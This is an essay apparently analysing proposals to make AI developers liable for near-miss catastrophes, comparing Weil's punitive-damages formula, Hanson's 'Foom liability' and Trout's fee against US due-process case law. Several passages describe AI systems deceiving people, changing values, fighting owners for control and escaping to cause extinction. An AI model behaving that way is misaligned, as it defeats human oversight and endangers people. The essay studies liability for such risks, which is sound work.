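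Weil is unclear about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but also writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. Suppose the drug trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong and causing $10 million of harm, and the system threatened no other compensable harm. Setting CT at the expected harm of $1 million gives a punitive award of $20 billion if the trial goes wrong, so the developer expects to pay $2 billion on average, the full cost of the risk it took. Setting CT at the actual harm of $10 million gives an award of $2 billion, so the developer expects to pay only $200 million. The first reading fits Weil's aim of making developers bear all the risk they create, but his own figures for the drug trial fit it only if the injuries were certain to happen. A developer would need to know which reading a court would use to work out what it might owe.

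N is the hardest term to estimate. Weil suggests that experts examine each route by which the model might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking that route and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, because the experts may have overlooked others.

The jury must set N ex ante, by asking what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, using information that the developer had or should have had. Weil warns against giving too much weight to the failure itself. This standard respects the retroactivity objection because it does not charge developers for risks that nobody could have recognised. However, Weil accepts that N may have no single correct value, and would let the jury choose any estimate that a reasonable person could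 have reached.

### An award worked out

The size of the damages depends heavily on how wide that range is. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. The second, with eight billion people alive, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. The punitive damages would total $81 billion.

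Now change only the estimate of the chance of extinction:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Charge for the extinction risk | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $80 billion | $81 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion | $801 billion |

These figures assign the whole expected harm to one case, whereas Weil would spread it over several. If the drug trial accounted for a tenth of the compensable harm and had an average elasticity, its participants would receive $8.1 billion in punitive damages. Spreading the harm makes each award smaller, but the highest estimate still produces an award 89 times as large as the lowest. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a jury could hear honest testimony supporting any of these sums.

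The value of a life is also open to dispute. American regulators use about $10 million, but tort awards tend to be lower, because almost no state's law compensates for what the dead person lost by dying. Weil points out that these rules, taken literally, would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doesn't expect a court to go that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rules.

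An award of $81 billion is also about eight times the largest insurance policy that Weil mentions. Spreading the cost of a catastrophe over smaller cases helps only if there are enough of them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers, Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With a $10 billion maximum, that would be $10 trillion, the value of a million lives. Extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, so there would have to be eight million near misses for each extinction. Even with the $1 trillion threshold in Weil's paper, there would have to be 80,000. He acknowledges that liability will deter too little if near misses are rare, and would then consider other measures, such as requiring government approval before release.

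### Why Weil would drop malice and recklessness

*Punitive Damages*, a chapter in a torts textbook, explains that American courts award punitive damages only when the defendant's behaviour was reprehensible and not merely unreasonable. They usually require malice or recklessness. The developer in the drug trial probably showed neither, since it believed its system was safe.

Weil would remove this requirement because a developer that meant no harm can still impose an uninsurable risk. His argument follows *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), an economic analysis which argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory's leaks each cause $1 million of harm, but its neighbours can trace only one leak in four. If the factory pays $1 million for each traced leak,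 it pays a quarter of the harm it causes. To face the full cost, it must pay $4 million for each traced leak, $3 million of it in punitive damages, whether or not its owner meant any harm.

Calandrillo (2012) agrees that there is "no justifiable basis" for requiring reprehensible or intentional conduct. The economic argument can also reduce awards. Calandrillo warns that enormous punitive damages for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much and raise prices. On this view, a company that is certain to be sued for all the harm it does should pay only compensation, however badly it behaved.

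Weil applies the argument to a developer that would escape liability because a catastrophe would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. The factory caused the three leaks that its neighbours failed to trace, so over time it pays for harm it has done, whereas the AI developer would pay for harm that never happened and, with odds of one in a million, almost certainly never would have. In the interview, Weil compared his proposal to the crime of attempted murder, which carries a heavier sentence than an ordinary assault even if the victim suffers the same injuries. But attempted murder requires an intention to kill, so the comparison supports punishing people for harm they tried to cause, which Weil's developer did not do.

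His proposal for strict liability widens the gap. Under negligence law, the participants would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems reliable. Courts also ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was speeding or texting, and not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil would therefore have courts treat training and releasing certain advanced AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. People who use dynamite or keep tigers must already pay for any injuries that result, even if they were careful. If courts made both changes, a developer could take every known precaution and still owe $81 billion in damages that the law calls punitive.

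### What Weil says about notice

Weil accepts that companies would need warning. He told AXRP that if courts acted alone, state courts would have to abandon the requirement of malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court would have to decide that punitive damages without that requirement were consistent with due process and that the companies had been "on adequate notice". He thought this was possible but unlikely.

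A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute. Weil thinks a statute might also provide much of the notice needed, because it would tell AI companies what to expect. Constitutional questions about the size of the awards would remain. A statute would also face political obstacles, because legislatures that change tort law nearly always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes legislatures will be more willing to act if the public becomes alarmed enough about AI to consider banning the most powerful models.

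His 2024 paper also discusses legislation "credibly announcing" strict liability and punitive damages before the first case in which they might apply. His main reason is deterrence. A developer takes more care only if it expects to pay, so in principle the scheme could succeed without any company ever paying an award. Courts are poorly placed to create that expectation because they make law only when a case comes before them.

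Deterrence and fairness often conflict, but here both favor announcing the rule in advance. An award under an unannounced rule cannot make the defendant more careful, because the defendant has already acted. It can only warn other developers, at a cost of $81 billion to the first defendant. Bentham's complaint that judges make law the way a man trains his dog, by waiting for it to do something wrong and then beating it, would fully apply to that defendant.

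But a rule announced before the first case can still come too late. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, a legislature passes Weil's statute in 2028, and the model causes a near miss in 2029. Weil's formula measures the risk at the time of training or release, so the developer would pay retroactively for a choice it made before the statute existed. A court could reasonably charge it for the risk of keeping the model available after the statute passed, because it would have had a fair chance to withdraw the model then.

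Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, called Weil's scheme an "unprecedented application" of punitive damages that might violate due process. If a court adopted the scheme in a case about OpenAI's tests of July 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could fairly say that Weil's articles described what a professor wanted the law to be, and that no court or legislature had made it law.

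### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson has a proposal that gives much more notice. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, changes its values, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson reasons that there should be many near misses for every scenario this extreme. If owners had to pay more the closer they came, they would also work to prevent the worst case. He would make liability strict, require insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

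D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum added to the harm, and F is a number greater than 1. N has a different meaning from Weil's N. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could perform a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
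- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Hanson leaves M and F for people to agree on. Suppose a legislature sets M at $1 million and F at 4, and the drug trial causes $10 million of harm. If the jury finds only that the system acted as an agent and deceived people, the owner owes $11 million × 4², or $176 million. If it also finds a wide range of tasks and negligent monitoring, the owner owes about $2.8 billion. If it finds all eight conditions, the owner owes about $721 billion.

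Hanson's sums can be as large as Weil's, but a developer can see before release how they arise. It knows that the multiplier cannot exceed 4⁸, or 65,536, and that better monitoring may remove one condition, which would cut the bill by three quarters. No jury has to estimate the probability of extinction. Hanson wanted a policy that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. People would still disagree about the risk when they chose M and F, but they would do so in the legislature before the developer acted, in keeping with the fair notice principle.

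Weil told AXRP that he found the formula "fairly arbitrary". Its conditions all carry equal weight, although some may be much more dangerous than others. Several are matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide whether a system that was partly improving itself met the condition. In the example above, that one decision would quadruple the award. Weil concluded that the formula might reduce the jury's discretion a little, but less than it appears to, and that it is only loosely related to the risk the developer took.

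These are good objections to Hanson's particular conditions, but better drafting could answer some of them. A statute could specify how much self-improvement counts, or give deception more weight than a wide range of tasks. Weil would welcome a formula whose terms juries could easily estimate, and said that a legislature could enact one, but he does not think anyone knows enough yet to produce a good one. A legislature may therefore have to choose between an accurate measure that can't be calculated beforehand and a crude one that can. If it regards the damages as punishment, fair notice is a reason to choose the crude measure.

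The model bill summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers another way to let developers know in advance what triggers liability. It would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable only after a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But the bill leaves the gap Weil set out to fill, because its strict liability would not cover the drug trial, with its $10 million of harm, and would come too late for any disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer.

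### Is the charge a price or a punishment?

Weil's supporters could argue that fair notice matters less here because the damages are punitive only in name. Courts punish people for things they should not have done, but Weil wants developers to go ahead whenever the benefits of a system exceed its risks, as long as they pay for those risks. He describes the effect as a "misalignment tax". A company that pays a tax has not done wrong, so it did not need advance warning that its conduct was wrong.

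This answers part of the objection. If the charge expresses no blame, the argument that punishment must be deserved no longer applies. A legislature that took the argument seriously would stop calling the money punitive damages, because a jury that awards them appears to condemn the defendant. Weil recognises this problem and suspects that courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell partly because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and are uncomfortable with imposing them on a company that may not even have been negligent.

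The need to plan remains, and it is stronger for a price than for a punishment. People can obey a ban on murder without knowing the sentence, but a price influences a decision only if the buyer knows roughly what it is. Restaurant customers who learn the price of a meal only after eating it had no chance to order something cheaper, even though the bill is not a fine. If the charge is a price, developers therefore need less warning that their conduct is wrong and more warning about how much it will cost.

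Strict liability does not break this rule, even though a company that uses dynamite cannot know in advance whose window it will break or what the repair will cost. The damage to the window limits the bill, and if the company doesn't pay, its neighbour must. When a catastrophe has not happened, there is no damage to limit the bill. The jury chooses the figure, perhaps between $9 billion and $801 billion, so officials or jurors could still use their discretion to ruin an unpopular company, even if the law calls the result a price.

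Weil answers that juries need not be accurate. As long as their errors are not biased in one direction, developers will expect to pay about the right amount on average. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but fairness concerns the defendant in a particular case. The $801 billion award is no fairer to the developer that receives it because another jury would have awarded $9 billion. Trout doubts that the argument works even for deterrence. He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and thinks companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm.

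Trout proposes a fee that is much closer to a real price. Developers of models above a certain size would pay the government for each training run, and the government would act as the insurer of last resort. An agency would survey experts, including the developers, about the likelihood of various disasters, and would reward informative and honest answers. It would set the scale of fees for a fixed period, such as a year. A developer could look up the fee before it started training and decide whether the model was worth the fee.

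Weil prefers liability to a tax because he thinks nobody can yet assess how risky a system is before release. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in their dangers. This is a sensible reason to doubt Trout's fee, but it also creates a problem for Weil, whose formula depends on the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before release. If a government agency's experts cannot estimate that risk well enough to set a fee, it is hard to see how a jury can fault the developer's estimate. Weil replies that the way a system fails can reveal what its developer knew or should have known. That will be true in some cases, for example if the developer's own tests had shown the system deceiving people, but other failures will reveal something that nobody could have known.

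What a statute calls the charge would probably not settle its legal status either. The Supreme Court's remark in *Landgraf* concerned openly punitive damages, and the European Court of Human Rights looks beyond labels. Under the European Court's criteria, Weil's charge resembles a tax because it depends on the risk rather than the developer's guilt, but it resembles a penalty because it is large and meant to deter.

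Suppose a court refuses to impose the charge on the developer of the drug-trial system because no statute had announced it before the release. Under strict liability, the participants would still receive their $10 million in compensation and would lose only the $2 billion for a catastrophe they did not suffer.

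## BMW v. Gore: notice of how large the punishment may be

An American court asked to award $81 billion for a near miss would have to consider whether the developer had fair notice of a punishment that large. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), a dispute over a car's paint, the U.S. Supreme Court established that requirement.

### The repainted car

In January 1990 Dr Ira Gore bought a new BMW from a dealer in Birmingham, Alabama, for $40,750.88. Nine months later he took it to a detailing shop, whose owner noticed that someone had repainted it. Acid rain had probably damaged the paint on the way from Germany. Since 1983, BMW's policy had been to repair such damage and sell the car as new, without telling the dealer, if the repair cost no more than 3% of the retail price. Repainting Gore's car had cost $601.37, about 1.5%.

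Gore sued for fraud. A former dealer testified that a repainted BMW was worth about 10% less, so the jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensation. His lawyer showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new nationwide, and suggested multiplying $4,000 by roughly a thousand. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court ruled that the jury should not have counted sales in other states, where BMW's policy may have been lawful, and cut the award to $2 million. BMW had sold only 14 of the cars in Alabama, so multiplying $4,000 by the number of Alabama sales would have produced $56,000.

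A few months before Gore's trial, another Alabama jury heard a similar complaint about the same policy from a buyer named Yates. It awarded Yates about as much compensation as Gore received, but no punitive damages. Even a company that knew its policy was fraudulent under Alabama law could not have predicted whether it would owe no punitive damages or $4 million.

The Supreme Court struck down the $2 million award by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that fairness requires notice of what conduct a state may punish and also "of the severity of the penalty that a State may impose". He cited criminal cases about retroactivity and surprise. In one, Florida had applied harsher sentencing guidelines to a crime committed before they existed. In another, a court had applied a new reading of a statute to past conduct. Stevens accepted that civil defendants do not receive all the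 protections of criminal law, but thought they too are protected against "judgments without notice".

The Court therefore treats an unforeseeably large award as similar to a retroactive penalty, even if the defendant's conduct was already unlawful. Larkmoor, a hypothetical AI company, had the same complaint when a court ordered it to pay $2 billion instead of a $1 million fine.

### The three guideposts

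The Court used three "guideposts" to decide whether BMW had received adequate notice:

- how reprehensible the conduct was
- the ratio between the punitive damages and the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff
- the civil or criminal penalties that legislatures had set for similar conduct

BMW's conduct was not very reprehensible. The paint did not affect safety or performance, and the company had not lied deliberately. Many states had statutes specifying which repairs a seller must disclose, and BMW's 3% limit matched the strictest. The Court thought an executive could reasonably have read those statutes as safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets their conditions, although no court had yet confirmed that reading.

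The punitive award was 500 times Gore's loss, and it would still have been 35 times the harm if the Court had counted the losses of all 14 Alabama buyers. Stevens refused to set a fixed limit, because an outrageous act may cause little economic loss. But he pointed out that the Court had once described a ratio of slightly over 4 to 1 as perhaps "close to the line", and that about 65 English laws passed between 1275 and 1753 had doubled, tripled or quadrupled damages.

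The comparison with civil penalties is the guidepost that bears most directly on notice, because a company can look up a fine before it acts. Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000. BMW could not have learned from that law, or from similar laws in other states, that its first 14 violations might cost it millions.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court later gave rough numbers for the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Curtis Campbell had caused a crash in Utah that killed one man and disabled another. State Farm, his insurer, refused to settle the claims for the $50,000 his policy covered and assured him his assets were safe. When a jury ordered Campbell to pay $185,849, the insurer's lawyer suggested that he and his wife put "for sale" signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the full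 amount, but the Campbells sued it for fraud and emotional distress. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

The Court found the punitive award excessive. It said that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages above single digits would satisfy due process. The limit might be lower still where compensation is already substantial, as it was here, and the Court thought the facts would probably justify punitive damages of about $1 million. The most comparable fine under Utah law was $10,000.

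### An $81 billion award

Suppose an AI near miss does $20 million of actual harm, and a jury uses Weil's formula to add $81 billion for the deaths the system might have caused.

How reprehensible the developer was depends on facts that the formula leaves out. According to *State Farm*, courts should ask whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant disregarded other people's health or safety, whether it acted repeatedly, and whether the harm resulted from malice or deceit or was merely an accident. If the system injured patients in a drug trial, the physical harm would count against the developer. But a developer that had tested honestly and believed the system was safe would do well on the other questions, while one that had hidden a failed safety test would do badly. A developer that had followed the strictest standard then in force could make BMW's argument, even if nobody had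 promised that meeting the standard was enough.

The ratio is about 4,050 to 1, eight times the ratio the Court called "breathtaking" in BMW's case. At 9 to 1, the highest single-digit ratio, the punitive damages would be $180 million. Since $20 million is substantial compensation, a court might allow only $20 million in punitive damages.

The comparison with statutory penalties also helps the developer. California's Unfair Competition Law, on which the state relies in its suit against OpenAI, sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation. Penalties under that law would reach $81 billion only after 32.4 million violations. If no statute penalised the developer's particular kind of carelessness, the developer could argue that it had even less warning than BMW, because there was no fine to look up.

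A court might allow an unusually high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages if the developer's conduct was especially reprehensible. But a court seems very unlikely to allow a ratio in the thousands when the victims have already received $20 million, unless it counts harm that could have happened but did not.

### Counting the harm that might have happened

Three years before it decided BMW's case, the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed an even higher ratio of punitive damages to actual harm in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). The oil company TXO had agreed to pay Alliance 22% of the revenue from oil and gas under a tract of about a thousand acres, then looked for a way to pay less. It spent $6,000 on a deed that it knew gave it no claim to the oil, tried to persuade a former holder of the coal rights to sign a false statement, and brought a frivolous lawsuit over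 the title. Alliance's only actual damages were $19,000 in legal costs. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

Stevens, writing for himself and two other justices, compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance estimated its potential loss at $5 million to $8.3 million. Stevens thought that even if the true figure was $1 million, the resulting ratio of 10 to 1 was not shocking. He quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars to punish him.

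Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented but accepted that potential harm can count when setting damages. She cited a 1766 English case in which the defendant had ordered two drummers to flog the plaintiff. The drummers flogged him lightly, and the court upheld damages out of proportion to his injuries because the drummers, not the defendant, had spared him worse harm.

These examples resemble Weil's near misses, in which luck also keeps the harm small. If a court accepted the comparison, the $81 billion award would easily pass the ratio test. Weil's formula sets punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the ratio to potential harm would be about 1 to 1.

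But the comparison has weaknesses. In its earlier decisions, the Court considered the harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct. A bullet fired into a crowd is likely to hit someone, whereas the catastrophes behind the $81 billion had chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The gunman, TXO and the man who ordered the flogging had also done something plainly wrong, which Weil's developer need not have done. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the TXO award because the company had acted with malice, and he warned that a case of negligence or strict liability "might present different issues".

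Someone would also have to prove the potential harm. O'Connor objected that no witness had given TXO's jury the figure of $5 million to $8.3 million, which Alliance's side produced only after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Kennedy agreed that the trial record could not support an award based on potential harm, because jurors may consider only the evidence before them. But Stevens thought the jury could have inferred that millions were at stake.

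The victims of an AI near miss would be unwise to rely on that leniency. They should expect to prove at trial both how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done, using witnesses whom the developer can cross-examine. Their best evidence might be the developer's own documents, as TXO's were for Alliance, which used an internal memorandum about nearby wells to estimate the value of the oil and gas. If a developer's risk assessment had put the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 10,000, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by that figure, but it could still argue that it had no legal notice that it would have to pay for the risk.

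### Harm to people outside the lawsuit

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle for the victims. Jesse Williams died of lung cancer after years of smoking Marlboros, and a jury found that their maker, Philip Morris, had deceived him about the danger. It awarded his estate about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The estate's lawyer had urged the jurors to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in Oregon over 40 years.

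The Court held, five to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Philip Morris had no chance to show that some other smoker had known the risks and ignored them. The jurors would also have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly the company had hurt them, which would make the award more arbitrary and give the company less notice of how large it could be.

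A plaintiff might argue that the decision does not cover a catastrophe that never happened, because Philip Morris had allegedly harmed other smokers, not just endangered them. However, the Court also said that the potential harm used in the ratio is limited to harm the conduct could have done to the plaintiff. In *TXO*, Stevens had been willing to consider possible harm to other victims too.

This limit removes almost all of Weil's charge. Suppose the near miss injured 200 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, and they were no more likely than anyone else to die in the feared catastrophes. The expected harm of $81 billion, spread over the world's eight billion people, comes to about $10 each, or $2,025 for the 200 plaintiffs together.

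| Potential harm added to the $20 million | Total harm | Ratio of the $81 billion award to that harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 4,050 to 1 |
| Expected deaths worldwide | $81.02 billion | about 1 to 1 |
| The plaintiffs' share of those expected deaths | $20.002 million | 4,050 to 1 |
| The deaths of all 200 plaintiffs, counted as if they were certain | $2.02 billion | 40 to 1 |

A court could bring the ratio into single digits only by counting everyone's expected deaths, and the U.S. Supreme Court has ruled out counting deaths among people who are not parties to the case. Even if the court treats the plaintiffs' own deaths as certain, which is generous to them, the ratio is still 40 to 1.

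The jury may nevertheless consider danger to the public when it decides how reprehensible the defendant was. The Court said that conduct which risks harm to many people is probably worse than conduct which risks harm to a few. Lawyers suing an AI developer could therefore tell the jury about the chance of a million deaths, but they could not ask it to charge the developer for the total value of those lives, which is what Weil's formula calculates.

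Stevens, this time in dissent, did not see the difference. He argued that if jurors increase an award because the defendant's conduct was worse for having hurt other people, they are punishing the defendant for hurting them. He compared this to giving a murderer a heavier sentence because his bomb also injured dozens of bystanders. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, a commentary subtitled "A Confusing Distinction", makes a similar criticism of the majority. Stevens's reasoning would help Weil, but the majority rejected it.

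### Exxon and the problem of unpredictable awards

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) arose from an oil spill off Alaska. In March 1989 the captain of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, who had drunk at least five double vodkas before sailing, left the bridge just before a difficult turn. The ship hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. A jury found the captain and Exxon reckless and awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against the company. An appeals court reduced this to $2.5 billion, and the Supreme Court reduced it again to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation.

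The Court decided the case under maritime law, which federal judges make themselves, so it did not need to interpret the Constitution. Studies had found that the median punitive award was smaller than the compensation. The Court worried mainly about the gap between ordinary awards and a few enormous ones. Justice David Souter wrote that a penalty should be predictable enough for even a "bad man" to see what is at stake before he acts. The phrase comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier justice, who had imagined a man who cares nothing for morality and wants to know only what the courts will do to him.

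The Court doubted that better-worded jury instructions would make awards consistent. It also rejected a fixed dollar limit, because injuries vary and judges might not be able to update the figure. It chose a maximum ratio of 1 to 1 between punitive and compensatory damages for maritime cases without exceptional blameworthiness. *Uncharted Waters*, a law review note, calls this the Court's first mathematical limit on punitive damages.

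On $20 million of harm, the same rule would allow $20 million in punitive damages. The rule does not bind a court hearing an AI case outside maritime law, and *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, a comment subtitled "The Perils of Judicial Punitive Damages Reform", argues that courts should not extend it. But the reasons for the rule are not specific to shipping. *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment* reads the decision as aimed more at the unpredictability of awards than at their size. On that reading, the worst feature of Weil's scheme is how much the award depends on a jury's estimate of the chance of extinction.

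Justice Stephen Breyer thought a formula could make large awards more predictable. He joined the majority in BMW's case but wrote separately that Alabama's rules for punitive damages were so loose that they hardly limited the courts. An economic theory, he suggested, might have supplied the missing limit. In his rough version, jurors would estimate the total harm caused by the defendant's conduct, divide it by the number of lawsuits likely to succeed, and add the cost of bringing a case. If the Alabama courts had used such a method, Breyer said, the Supreme Court might have had reason to defer to them.

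This is encouraging for Weil, whose formula also divides a total among the expected cases. But Breyer was discussing economic harm that the defendant had caused by selling repainted cars, which can be counted, while Weil's formula requires an estimate of the probability of extinction. Breyer also allowed that legal standards such as "reasonable care" need not be precise, provided they impose some limit. Weil's formula is detailed, but it limits the award very little as long as estimates of that probability differ so widely.

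Utah's highest court had already used the economic argument in *State Farm*, relying partly on testimony that the insurer's misconduct was so well hidden that courts would punish it in at most one case in 50,000. If a court multiplied damages by 50,000 to account for the unpunished cases, $1 million of harm would justify damages of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the Utah court's justifications as irrelevant to whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

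### Do the guideposts give notice?

A company reading the BMW decision in 1996 would have struggled to predict how large a punishment it might face. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the guideposts "mark a road to nowhere". The Court had not said how to weigh them, and had left room for other considerations to override them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also dissenting, wrote that the Court had only a "raised eyebrow" test, under which an award was too big when five of the nine justices objected to it. In *TXO*, Kennedy had complained that "grossly excessive" means little without a standard to compare the award against.

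The criticism is awkward for a doctrine based on notice, because a judge applies the guideposts after the verdict and a defendant may not learn the constitutional limit on its punishment until years after it acted. Even so, applying an unclear limit late does less harm than imposing an unclear punishment, because the limit can only reduce what the defendant pays.

The objection also became somewhat weaker after *State Farm*, because a company can now estimate a rough ceiling for most cases by multiplying the harm it might do by nine. A developer that expects a failure to cause $20 million in harm can plan for punitive damages of up to $180 million. If a court then awarded $81 billion, the developer could argue that the Supreme Court's decisions had led it to expect far less.

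Critics of the ratio object to proportionality itself, and the chapter *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* is subtitled "The Misguided Legacy of Proportionality". Tying punishment to actual harm does work badly for near misses, because it lets the developer benefit from luck. The man who breaks a pair of glasses with a bullet would owe at most $90. The Court left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic loss, but each such exception makes the ceiling harder to predict.

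Some justices would have left limits on punitive damages to the states. As the Federalist Society summarises the *State Farm* dissents, Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas thought due process does not protect anyone against excessive punitive damages, and Ginsburg thought the Court was intruding on an area traditionally left to the states. If the Court adopted the Scalia and Thomas view, developers would lose their federal due process argument about the size of an award, though state law could still limit the amount.

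### A penalty written in a statute

A legislature could supply much of the missing notice by stating the penalty before developers act. In *TXO*, O'Connor gave the example that punitive damages of $5,000 look excessive when the victim lost $1, but less so if a statute already sets a $50,000 penalty for the same conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise said judges should give "substantial deference" to the penalties legislatures choose. If a statute passed in 2027 set a maximum of $1 billion for releasing an AI system without a specified containment test, a developer that skipped the test in 2028 could not claim to be surprised by the sum.

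Many state legislatures have used this power to protect defendants. Ginsburg's dissent in BMW v. Gore listed the limits on punitive damages in force or under consideration in the mid-1990s. Colorado generally limited them to the amount of actual damages, Connecticut capped them at twice the compensation in product liability cases, and Virginia capped them at $350,000. A law like Virginia's would reduce the $81 billion award to $350,000. A legislature that wanted Weil's scheme would have to exempt it from any such limit.

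Ginsburg also listed states that took a share of punitive damages, such as Georgia, which claimed 75%. Weil's AI safety fund would work similarly, but it would make the award look more like a criminal fine. Stevens made this point about state shares in *Philip Morris*, where Oregon was due to receive part of the money. That resemblance strengthens the case for requiring a law that was already in force when the developer acted.

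A state would also have trouble penalizing a developer for risks to the whole world. In BMW v. Gore, the Court said that a state must justify its penalties by its interest in protecting its own consumers and economy, although Congress could make rules for the entire nation. A state with 40 million people has 0.5% of the world's population, so if it could penalize a developer only for the expected deaths of its own residents, the $81 billion would fall to $405 million.

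Even a penalty fixed by statute can be unfair if nobody can tell what conduct will incur it. In *Southwestern Telegraph & Telephone Co. v. Danaher* (1915), the Court set aside $6,300 in penalties against a telephone company for enforcing a rule meant to make customers pay their monthly bills promptly. Courts in other states had approved such rules, and the company had no way to get a judge's opinion on its own rule before enforcing it. An AI developer could make the same argument against a $1 billion penalty for releasing a system without "reasonable care" if it had nobody to ask how much testing that required.

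## Wyndham and Kerr-McGee: does a company need a written safety standard first?

In *Danaher*, the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled the penalties because the telephone company could not find out whether its billing rule was lawful. Two years earlier, in *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court had accepted criminal punishment under a standard hardly more precise. Prosecutors had charged traders in turpentine and rosin with conspiring to restrain and monopolise that trade. By then the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibited only unreasonable restraints. The defendants objected that nobody could know beforehand which restraints a jury would find unreasonable.

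Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that in many parts of the law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" a matter of degree, which means estimating it as a jury later does. Someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was. The Court still reversed the convictions, but only because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

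A year later, Holmes limited this reasoning in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky had in effect made it a crime for companies in a combination to charge more than the price their goods would have fetched in an imaginary normal market. Holmes struck the law down because nobody could work out that price. He explained that people who have to judge how dangerous an act is can rely on precedents and familiar practice, which make it fairly easy to stay on the safe side. On this view, a developer can fairly be punished for misjudging "reasonable care" only if it had comparable precedents or practice to rely on.

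### Wyndham's three break-ins

Data security cases raised the same question a century later. In 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began suing companies over poor security. It relied on a ban on "unfair" business practices that Congress had passed in 1938, before companies stored customers' details on computer networks.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (Ambro, 2015) recounts the FTC's allegations against a hotel company. The appeals court had to treat these allegations as true at that stage of the case. According to the FTC, Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and connected their computers to its own network. It let the hotels store payment card details as readable text. On at least one hotel's system, the user name and password were both "micros", the name of the company that made the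 software.

In April 2008 hackers entered the local network of a hotel in Phoenix and guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. They returned in March 2009 and took the card details of about 50,000 customers of 39 hotels. Wyndham didn't notice for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found malicious software from the previous attack on more than 30 hotels' computers. In late 2009 a third intrusion exposed about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it only after cardholders complained to a credit card company. The fraud cost at least $10.6 million in total.

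Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice because the FTC had never said which security measures the law required. The court disagreed. It reasoned that criminal laws must give the most notice, while a civil law that regulates business fails only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. Companies have to plan carefully anyway and can be expected to read the law first.

When a court defers to an agency's reading of a rule, companies must have been able to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty". This test is stricter because the agency may choose any reasonable interpretation, including one that reflects the politics of the day, whereas a lawyer can usually predict how a court will read a statute. Wyndham wanted the stricter test, but it had insisted seven times during the case that the FTC had produced no interpretation that deserved deference. The court accepted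 that position and said that the company was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

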